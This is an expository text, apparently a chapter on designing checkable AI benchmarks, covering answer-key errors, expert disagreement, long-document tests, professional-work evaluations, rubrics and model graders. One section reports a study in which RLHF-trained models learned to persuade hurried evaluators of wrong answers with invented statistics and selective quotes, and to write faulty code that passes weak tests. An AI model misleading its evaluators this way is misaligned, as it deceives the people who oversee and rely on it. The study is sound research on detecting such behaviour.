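GPT-4 scored 39% when the test appeared. The strongest models now answer more than nine in ten questions correctly. OpenAI reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025. Scores also depend on how the tester runs and marks the test. *The Metanym Game* (June 2026) reports 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its own runs, with missing answers counted as wrong. When the researchers accepted only explicit final answers, the score fell to 77.3%, a difference of seven questions due only to the marking. They also could not rule out that newer and larger models had seen more of this public test in training.

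A model that scores 92.4% misses about 15 of the 198 questions, and some of those misses may be due to errors in the answer key. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), new experts went through the whole set and marked seven questions as unreliable because they disagreed with the original question writers. For several of the seven, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt. If the model missed all seven, they would account for almost half its errors. But an expert's disagreement doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong, so the seven questions are better described as disputed.

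*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used statistics to find items whose answer key fits badly with the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covered (3.6%), compared with 874 of 19,164 items across all its benchmarks (4.6%). On the flagged questions, weak models answered almost at random, while strong ones converged on the same option, which the key marks wrong. Either a wrong key or a well-designed false option that tempts anyone with partial knowledge would produce this pattern. The researchers did not try to determine which it was and treated every GPQA key as correct, because non-experts could not reliably judge the questions.

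Someone with the right training therefore has to check each apparent error. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a review in which experts sorted failures on physics tests by cause. They counted a failure as the model's only if the problem was well posed, the reference solution was correct and the model's answer was wrong. Some of the other failures came from grading programs that did not recognise a correct formula in an equivalent form, and some from problems that left out a necessary assumption.

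Using one expert as the judge is risky when the model is right more often than the expert. Suppose an expert is right on 74% of questions and a model on 92%, and their errors are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it is the model about four times out of five. If the expert answers each question and marks the model wrong whenever they disagree, most of the answers marked wrong will be correct.

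### Three minutes to judge an answer

A checker may also lack time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on the approval of hurried people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people rate responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the second model rates highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the chatbot may learn to produce wrong answers of that kind.

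The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers used readers without a time limit to determine the right answers about the passages, and an average of 34 tests per problem to determine whether the programs were correct.

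For the passage questions, Wen and colleagues tried one reward that predicted how people judge arguments about these passages and another that came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This was a fair imitation of how people checked programs, since their evaluators in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

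The table gives the results in per cent. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgments, before | Wrong judgments, after | Wrong responses accepted, before | Wrong responses accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
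| Programs | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. Evaluators worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the passage questions in both conditions, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model got better at defending wrong answers, using invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

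These evaluators were poor checkers from the start. Their error rate on the passage questions was already above 40%, and guessing between two options would give 50%. Reading a whole passage in three minutes would require a speed of over 1,200 words per minute, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming reward was also designed to copy a weak check, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to pass weak checks. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, because that reward was unrelated to these passages. A model that the researchers trained with a reward for actual correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong.

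The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and the study covers two tasks, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. People building a task set should measure the false positive rate again for each new model, because a checker's record on an older model's mistakes may not predict how well they check a model trained on people's approval.

### When the experts disagree

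Many expert judgments have no right answer, unlike GPQA questions, which have one even if few people know it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. It shows how much work it takes to get a stable label from experts.

The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts that described a research problem. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them read the three proposals for each prompt, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This took each researcher about ten minutes per proposal, or roughly 90 hours in total. The annotators working with Kamoi and colleagues labelled all 900 responses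 in the same time.

Before researchers discussed their preferences in pairs, they agreed with colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 68% by using only scores given after discussion and with strong confidence. They credit the combination of the two steps, but the evidence that discussion helped is thin. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Among strong-confidence judgments, it rose from 59% to 68%, but this could easily be chance because there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

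The final test keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals with a strong-confidence judgment, in which one researcher scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate often combines scores from two people because no other researcher had rated both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%.

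The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the other models scored between about 41% and the high fifties. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% roughly four times in ten. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, which suggests some skill, but the test is too small to measure how much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models of the time on general tests of agents.

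Part of the gap between models and people seems to come from how the models interpreted the task. Fable 5 was correct on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, but on only about four of the 18 pairs from the same prompt. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. The models got the same instructions but still gave the prompt a lot of weight, and removing the prompt raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

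Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their judgments, and that ten minutes is too little time to judge a research proposal carefully. One of the makers accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Because the ten researchers came from only two research organisations, their labels may also reflect tastes they share.

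What does a label mean when the experts disagree? The recorded discussions help to answer this. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, in 5% it was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt, and in 9% one of them didn't know of relevant earlier work. More care or better writing could remove most of these. In another 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment might settle. In 21% they differed over how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. No amount of checking will turn that last kind of disagreement into an error by one side. (The remaining 19% had other causes.)

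Researchers can try to score answers by their outcomes instead of by expert opinion. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed experiments for a fixed research problem, and a separate coding model ran them. The score is how much computing power they needed to reach a given result, so nobody had to judge whether an idea sounded good. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the low scores on TASTE, because running a series of experiments is a different skill from predicting colleagues' preferences. But this method works only for problems where someone can run the experiment. For other problems, the label should keep each expert's verdict and reasons, so that later users can distinguish a model's mistake from an answer that some experts would accept.

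### More experts, and more from each one

Using several experts helps if they make different mistakes. If each is right 74% of the time on a yes-or-no judgment and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 83% of the time. In practice, experts tend to fail on the same difficult or ambiguous items, so the gain is smaller. They should record their verdicts before talking to each other, because discussion can spread one person's mistake to the group and hide their initial disagreement.

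Written reasons give a second expert something definite to check. In the GPQA audit for *FindTheFlaws*, the final reviewers revised 45 of the 191 step-by-step solutions they kept. The letter in the answer key stayed the same, so comparing letters would have missed the faults in those solutions. Reasons are less helpful when they come from the model being tested, because a model can learn to write persuasive reasons for wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues found with questions about passages.

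Expert time is scarce, so it should go where errors are most likely. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used the correlations between models' answers to pick fifty suspect test questions for experts to review. Experts still need to check an occasional random sample of unflagged questions to find out what such a filter misses.

### Help from other models

A model can also help a person find faults. Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

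General-purpose models were much less helpful at the time. Kamoi and colleagues tested 12 of them as error detectors in 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus missed most of the errors that human annotators had found, and open models often reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. Letting several models vote did not help. Models have improved greatly since, so these results may not hold for current ones. Newer tests also cover harder judgments. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone runs the study. Its labels come from reviewers' assessments, and experts also judged 327 of the proposals from the text alone.

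The helper may also share the error it is meant to catch. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys of 612 medical questions, including every question that all twelve tested models had missed and, for comparison, 60 that all twelve had solved. The auditor did not see the models' answers or which group a question came from, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. It flagged 136 keys, and 125 flags remained after a second review. On 94 of the questions that no model solved, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. Of these 94 questions, 59 were still flagged after that review, and in 45 cases the auditor had picked the same answer as the models.

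In those 45 cases, the answer keys may be wrong or outdated, since medical guidance changes, and the models may all be right. Alternatively, the auditor may have learned the same misconception as the other models from similar training data. Hiding their answers from the auditor prevents copying but doesn't make it independent of them. A second auditor from another developer has the same weakness if both companies trained on much the same text. Resolving this requires outside evidence, so the researchers released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

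To find out whether a helper makes people better checkers, researchers can give it to people who know less than the question requires and score them against experts. They need to measure at least how well the person does alone, how well the helper does alone, and how well the two do together. If the pair does no better than the helper alone, the person adds nothing. In an experiment of this kind by Khan and colleagues (2024), two models argued for opposing answers about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. However, the debaters could quote the story and the judges could see that the quotations were genuine, an advantage they would not have with a hard physics question.

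*FindTheFlaws* provides material for the harder case. Its experts wrote a correct and a flawed solution to each GPQA question they kept, and tried to make the flaws subtle enough to fool a non-expert. Researchers know where the flaws are, but Kamoi and colleagues' objection to invented errors applies here too. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had separated sabotaged programs from sound ones almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on wrong answers that arose from ordinary RLHF.

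## How to make long documents and long projects checkable

An annotator may understand every sentence of a long document and still be unable to check a response about it, because reading the document takes too long. Large pieces of professional work present the same problem. Test designers can reduce the time needed by having a program work out the answer, recruiting people who already know the text, or narrowing what the checker has to decide.

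### The cost of one judgment

The 67 books in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) average about 98,600 words, which takes about six and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. An annotator who read a new book for each of 500 items would need about 3,300 hours. At the $18 to $30 an hour that these researchers paid, the reading would cost between $59,000 and $99,000. Writing 15 items about each book would cut the reading to about 220 hours.

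Professional work is even more expensive to check. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts judged deliverables, the files a worker hands over at the end of a job. The jobs took a professional 404 minutes on average, and judging one took 109 minutes, or $86 at median wages. If review time grew in proportion to the work, which it may not, judging a 40-hour week's work would take nearly 11 hours, and 500 such judgments would take roughly 5,400 hours and cost roughly $255,000.

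### Planted facts and computed answers

The easiest long-text test to make and grade is the "needle in a haystack". A researcher inserts a sentence such as "The spare key is under the blue flowerpot" into a long text and asks the model where the spare key is. The researcher knows the answer in advance, so a program can grade the response, and a longer text adds no checking work.

Models soon got almost perfect scores on this test. In results that Karpinska and colleagues collected in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo found the planted fact in texts of 128,000 tokens 100% of the time, and Command R, an open model, found it 98% of the time. A model can find the sentence by looking for the words in the question, and the sentence stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it. The task gets harder if the question shares no words with the sentence, for example "Where should someone who is locked out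 look?", but the answer still depends on one line of the text.

A program can also compute an answer that depends on the whole text. Suppose a file lists 3,000 invented orders, each with a customer, a date and a price, and the model has to say which customer spent the most in March. The program that wrote the file can calculate the answer exactly, and anyone who doubts it can run the calculation again. The designer can make the file ten times longer, or generate a new one if the old one leaks.

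However, the answer is reliable only when the program can recognise what the question asks about. A program can count how often the name Anna appears in a novel, but it can't reliably count the scenes in which Anna lies, so computed tasks test record-keeping more than understanding. Their difficulty also depends on the harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory and budget during a test. A model that can run code may solve the orders task in seconds by writing the same program the designer wrote.

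RULER, a set of synthetic tests from 2024, combines several kinds of planted fact with other tasks that a program can generate. Karpinska and colleagues compared five models, which scored between 43.3% and 94.4% on RULER at 128,000 tokens. The models ranked in the same order on the researchers' own test about novels, but their scores were much lower. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, scored 94.4% on RULER and 48.1% on the novels. Five models is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that synthetic tests can rank models reasonably well while greatly overstating how well they understand a book.

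### Readers who already know the book

For NoCha, the test about novels, 18 freelancers and five volunteers wrote pairs of claims about recent novels they had already read, which avoided the work of reading books for the test. In each pair, one claim is true and the other is false, and both concern the same event or character. The readers also explained in a sentence or two why each false claim was false.

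Readers could write six to ten pairs an hour, at $3 to $5 a pair. The 1,001 pairs cost about $2,800, and further checks brought the total to $3,330. Paying people at the same rates to read all 67 books would have added at least $7,900. The makers chose 63 books that came out in 2023 or 2024, to keep them out of the models' training data, and the other four were classics.

One pair of claims is about a fantasy mystery in which someone finds a key in a wooden chest. In the true claim, a skilled character can't work out what kind of portal the key opens, and in the false claim she can. The "key" turns out to be the cure for a poison, so it doesn't open a portal. A reader who remembers this can judge the pair at once, but an annotator who only searched the text for "key" could easily miss it.

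Each model received the whole book and one claim at a time, and had to answer true or false. It got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly. A model that guesses at random will get 25% of pairs right, and one that always answers "false" will get none, although it judges half the claims correctly.

The table shows some of the results from mid-2024, in per cent. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of pairs in which the model gave both claims the same verdict.

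| Model | Pairs right | True claims right | False claims right | Same verdict on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 42 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4 | 82.2 | 64.7 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1 | 59.7 | 83.7 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0 | 55.3 | 83.5 | 57 |
| Command R | 19.6 | 59.3 | 52.8 | 73 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50 |

The models did not all judge the same pairs, because some books were too long for some models and the Gemini models refused to process others. On the 354 pairs that all the closed models judged, the top four models kept the same ranking.

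The last column shows how a model can do worse than chance. Command R gave both claims the same verdict in almost three-quarters of pairs, and each of those pairs counts as a failure. The design also helps anyone collecting errors. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so when a model gives both the same verdict, anyone can tell that one verdict is wrong without opening the book. GPT-4o did this in 258 of the 273 pairs it failed.

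To measure how well people do, the makers hired a second reader for each of six books. These readers agreed with the labels on 148 of 152 single claims, or 97.4%, while GPT-4o judged about 77% of single claims correctly. GPT-4o's 55.8% score is for pairs, and the readers would get about 95% of pairs right if their mistakes were independent.

Much of the difficulty came from having to combine information from different parts of the book. For a sample of 121 pairs, readers noted how much text someone would need to judge each one. The closed models got 59.8% right when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6% when it took a longer passage, and 41.6% when it took the whole book. Unrelated text also lowered accuracy for some models. On four collections of short stories, models judged the same claims with either the relevant story alone or the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus did up to 44.5 percentage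 points worse with the whole collection, while the Gemini models were fairly robust.

A correct true-or-false label doesn't show that a model understood the book. Three of the benchmark's makers read the models' explanations for claims the models had labelled correctly, using seven books they knew. They found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who helped to dispose of a body, but supported its answer with a sentence that appears nowhere in the novel. Only someone who had read the book could easily catch that, so studying a model's reasoning still requires people who know the book.

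All of these models are now more than two years old, and later ones did better on other long-text tests. On *LongBench v2*, whose texts run to 2 million words, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.3% in March 2025. It scored 71.0% on texts of more than 128,000 words and 56.3% on those between 32,000 and 128,000. A longer text doesn't always make a question harder, so a designer should test a current model on a few dozen pairs before paying for a thousand.

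### Blind comparison with a professional

A task such as drawing up a budget or a floor plan rarely has a single right answer, so OpenAI's GDPval test compares the model's work with a professional's. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task went through at least three reviews. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks.

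For each of those 220 tasks, an expert in the same occupation sees the request and source files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting half credit when one saw a tie and the other a winner. Two people picking winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

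Some of the disagreement is about taste, which a comparison can't separate from correctness. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy and following instructions but had the lower overall score. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting faults, among other things, its win rate rose by five points. Clients care about layout, so it belongs in a test of professional quality, but including it is a problem for researchers who want to know how often a model gets something wrong.

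Losing a comparison is also weak evidence of an error. The researchers showed other experts a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The experts judged only about 29% to be bad or catastrophic, and they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases. They considered most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

A win rate has no natural ceiling, because researchers can replace the professional's work with a stronger model's. GDPval-AA, a version of the test, rates models by comparing them with one another. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 led it in June 2026. CodingFleet's *claude fable 5 complete review* gives Anthropic's figures as 1,932 for Fable 5 and 1,890 for the next model. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 42-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. These ratings don't show how often either model matches a professional.

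### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index uses a measure closer to pass or fail. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9.

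In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators see the client's brief, the freelancer's deliverable and the model's. They judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version as the commissioned work, and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. They write down their reasons, and the majority decides. The team first tried detailed rubrics, which list separate criteria for grading a response, but gave them up because a deliverable could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

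An evaluation took only 11.4 minutes on average, about a tenth of the time for GDPval, although the projects were much longer. Evaluations were probably quick because most of the work was obviously inadequate. Nearly 18% of the models' deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, and an evaluator can stop after finding one fatal fault. An evaluator has to look at all of a deliverable before accepting it, so checking will probably take longer as models improve.

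The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but they rejected almost everything. Two people who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94.2% of the time, so the figure is poor evidence that evaluators would recognise the same successes. When they compared two models' deliverables and could pick either one or call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on acceptance to fall as the models' work became more complex, and it needs measuring again now that models pass far more often.

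The next table shows how quickly the pass rate has risen.

| Published | Model | Projects passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the last one from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the rise between October and July is due to a better harness. By July, models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second copy of the model that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5) ran out. Still, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is far too large to be noise on 240 projects. Scores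 on the test can still rise a lot, and it produces many failures that people can confirm.

### Turning a long report into ten questions

Rubrics are still useful when the work contains facts that someone can look up. In an invented example, a model receives the 50-page annual report of a town's water company and has to write a two-page memo for the town council, explaining why costs rose in 2025 and recommending whether to allow a 6% price rise. An expert reads the report once and writes ten yes-or-no criteria for the memo, noting the report page needed to check each one.

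| | Does the memo ... | Page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | give the 2025 operating cost as $48.2 million? | 6 |
| 2 | give the increase over 2024 as $4.1 million, or about 9%? | 6 |
| 3 | name energy as the largest cause of the increase? | 11 |
| 4 | identify $0.9 million of the increase as a one-off storm repair? | 14 |
| 5 | mention that the energy contract ends in June 2026? | 22 |
| 6 | state that the reserve fund cannot pay for running costs? | 27 |
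| 7 | use the corrected leakage rate of 18%, not the 15% in the summary? | 31 |
| 8 | recommend allowing, refusing or changing the 6% rise? | 37 |
| 9 | state that the rise would bring in $2.9 million a year? | 38 |
| 10 | report the auditor's reservation about pension costs? | 44 |

If a page has 400 words, an annotator who doesn't know the report would need about 80 minutes to read all of it. Reading the memo and the nine different pages listed in the table takes less than 20 minutes. Several of the criteria also target likely mistakes. A model that relies on the summary will give the wrong leakage rate, and one that reads only the cost tables may treat the storm repair as a permanent expense.

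A memo can meet all ten criteria and still be badly wrong. It might add that the regulator fined the company twice, which the report never mentions. None of the criteria covers fines, and a checker would have to read or search all 50 pages to confirm that the report doesn't mention them. The memo might identify the storm repair as a one-off and then include it in next year's costs to justify the price rise. It might leave out a large loan due in 2027 that the expert also overlooked. Or it could put the auditor's reservation in a footnote where no councillor will notice it.

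Requiring a page number for every factual statement in the memo helps annotators catch invented facts, because they can check whether the page supports the statement. If two of a memo's 30 factual statements are false, a spot check of ten chosen at random will find at least one of them only 56% of the time, so for a short memo it is better to check all 30. Someone who knows the subject needs to check separately for faulty reasoning, and experts may disagree about it.

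The total score can also mislead. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubrics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a second round in November, with newer models, none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is ready to use. In the water company example, a memo with the wrong operating cost would score 90%, but the council still could not rely on it. A rubric should therefore mark the essential criteria, and a response that fails any of them should fail as a whole.

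### Letting a model do the grading

Because people are slow and expensive, many researchers give the grading to another model. OpenAI trained one to compare GDPval deliverables, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models tend to favour their own responses. Random disagreements between experts largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but a preference for one developer's style remains however many tasks the test has.

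Agreement between model graders doesn't rule out a shared bias. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used three models from different developers as graders on the GDPval tasks, with the tasks' rubrics, and the models agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of verdicts.

The Center for AI Safety built a model grader for the Remote Labor Index that opened the files in real applications. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, about the same share that people had passed. On two newer models, the grader was more lenient than people. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 deliverables that the grader passed. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

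Such a grader can miss flaws like the one in a GPT-5.5 deliverable for a client who wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that should have produced the picture was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry. The Center for AI Safety argues that model graders are weak at operating this kind of software for the same reason as the models they grade.

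Page numbers in the criteria make a model grader's job easier, since it only has to compare a statement with a page. But if the grader judges each of ten criteria correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly fail at least one criterion in 26% of perfect memos. A researcher who requires all ten would then record many errors that the tested model never made. A person can correct these quickly by rechecking each failed criterion, which means reading only one page. The person should also recheck a random sample of the passes for each new model.

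## How to find tasks that people can do and models get wrong

A test can avoid both expert knowledge and long texts if it targets something people do easily and the best models still do badly. Two projects looked for such tasks. ReaLMistake, a 2024 dataset, contains errors models made in short written tasks. The ARC-AGI series, which began in 2019, consists of visual puzzles that people can solve without training. Both showed large gaps between people and the models of the time. Such gaps can close quickly, and the best score on the newest ARC-AGI puzzles rose from below 1% to 99.9% within about six months in 2026.

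### Starting from errors that people agree on

Kamoi and colleagues built ReaLMistake to test whether models can detect errors in other models' responses. They rejected school mathematics because it was too easy, and expert questions and very long texts because these were too hard to check. They also rejected summarising, because readers disagree about which points are important and so can't say for certain that a summary is wrong. Word sorting and chess produce clear errors, but not the kind that people meet when they use a model for real work.

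The team began with four kinds of error that people can usually agree on: reasoning badly, breaking an explicit instruction, misreporting a text in the prompt, and getting a fact wrong. Models of the time were known to be bad at following several requirements at once, comparing texts, and noticing small mistakes, so the team then designed three tasks around these weaknesses.

In the first task, the model writes a maths word problem and solves it. Every prompt contains the same general rules, such as that the problem must have only one answer. It also contains a few specific requirements, such as a phrase to include or a type of number to use. GPT-4 derived these requirements from existing algebra questions.

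In the second task, the model compares a sentence from Wikipedia with extracts from the web pages that the article cites, and decides whether they support every part of the sentence. One sentence said that the rugby league player Mick Adams was born in Widnes, England, and died aged 65 in Tamworth, Australia. The evidence was a BBC report that he had died at 65 and had once captained Widnes, but it didn't say where he was born or died. GPT-4 ignored his age and wrote that the report confirmed his birthplace. It concluded that it was unclear whether the evidence supported the sentence, but the correct verdict was that the evidence did not support it.

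In the third task, the model answers a factual question, or rejects it if it contains a mistake. The team took questions that Wikipedia can answer and had GPT-4 add a slightly wrong detail. An invented example is "What is the birthplace of the scientist who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for explaining the photoelectric effect?" A model that answers "Ulm" has recognised Albert Einstein but missed that his prize was in physics. The models had to rely on memory, so the task may be much easier in a modern harness that lets a model look up each detail on the web.

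| Task | Average prompt for GPT-4 (tokens) | GPT-4 responses with errors | Llama 2 70B responses with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a maths problem | 252 | 87 of 140 | 128 of 160 |
| Check a claim against evidence | 523 | 88 of 140 | 129 of 160 |
| Answer or reject a question | 119 | 87 of 140 | 130 of 160 |

Each model's error rate is surprisingly similar across three very different tasks, at about 62% for GPT-4 and 80% for Llama 2. Even if each model's true rate were the same on all three tasks, chance would produce counts this close for both models only about once in 700 times. The makers may have balanced the datasets, in which case the 62% is a result of that balancing and doesn't measure how often GPT-4 failed.

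### Why long lists of requirements produce errors

A model that is good at following each instruction can still fail often when it has to follow many. If it meets each of $k$ requirements with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - p^k$$

A typical prompt in the first task has seven general rules and up to four specific requirements. A model that meets each of the 11 requirements 92% of the time will break at least one of them in 60% of its responses.

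This source of difficulty shrinks as models improve. If the same model met each requirement 99% of the time, it would fail the task only 10% of the time. To bring the failure rate back to 60%, a designer would need about 91 requirements, and an annotator would have to check them all.

The requirements also have to be clear and consistent, which they were not in one of the real items. It asked for a problem about relative speed on a circular track that included the phrase "Marla completes 32 laps around the track per hour". The solution had to involve division and rounding to the nearest whole number. GPT-4 wrote a problem in which Marla runs alone on a 400-metre track, and correctly calculated that she covers 32 kilometres in two and a half hours. The annotators marked the response wrong because a problem with one runner doesn't involve relative speed and the solution doesn't round anything.

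They also marked GPT-4's response down for containing no number with two decimal places. Under the item's rules, the solution should include integers, numbers with one or two decimal places and fractions, and no other type, which could mean that it must contain all of these or only that it may. The general rules also forbid approximation, which conflicts with the instruction to round. GPT-4's response fails on relative speed anyway, but annotators might have disagreed about how to label a better one.

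### Checking one response

A clearer item might ask the model for a word problem and a solution that meet the six requirements in the table below. Suppose the model writes this problem: "Ana and Ben live 45 km apart. At half past nine they set off by bicycle towards each other. Ana rides at 16 km an hour, and Ben, who is 15, rides at 14 km an hour. At what time do they meet?" Its solution adds the speeds to get 30 km an hour, divides 45 by 30 to get 1.5 hours, and answers 11 o'clock.

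| | Requirement | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two people travel towards each other. | Yes | Ana and Ben do. |
| 2 | The problem contains the words "half past nine". | Yes | They are in the second sentence. |
| 3 | The solution adds two speeds. | Yes | 16 + 14 = 30 |
| 4 | The problem and the solution contain only whole numbers. | No | The solution contains 1.5. |
| 5 | The solution uses every number in the problem. | No | It doesn't use Ben's age. |
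| 6 | The answer is a time of day, and it is correct. | Yes | An hour and a half after 9:30 is 11:00. |

The response's answer is correct, but the response fails two of the six requirements. A grader that checked only the answer would pass it. An annotator needs only school arithmetic to find both faults, and can point to the exact words that cause them. The model could have met requirement 4 by working in minutes, since 45 km at half a kilometre a minute takes 90 minutes, but people might then argue about whether "half" counts as a whole number. The model could avoid this by saying that they cover 1 km every 2 minutes.

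### People and models as error detectors

The ReaLMistake annotators were 14 university teachers and graduate students. They practised on difficult examples until they understood the instructions, which took about two weeks. One person then labelled each response and another verified the label. Annotators could also mark a response "not sure". The team discarded 3.8% of responses because the label was a matter of opinion or the error was of some other kind, such as bad grammar.

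To find out how reliably people could detect the errors, three annotators judged a sample of about 35 responses for each combination of task and model. Two measures describe the result. Precision $P$ is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall $R$ is the share of real errors that the checker reports. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The experts' average F1 was 95.7%. They scored higher on Llama 2's responses (99.4%) than on GPT-4's (92.0%), so the stronger model's errors were already somewhat harder to find.

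The next table shows recall, in per cent, on GPT-4's responses in early 2024.

| Detector | Maths problems | Claims and evidence | Questions with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 81.8 | 95.5 | 86.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9 | 38.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 48.0 | 6.8 | 11.5 |
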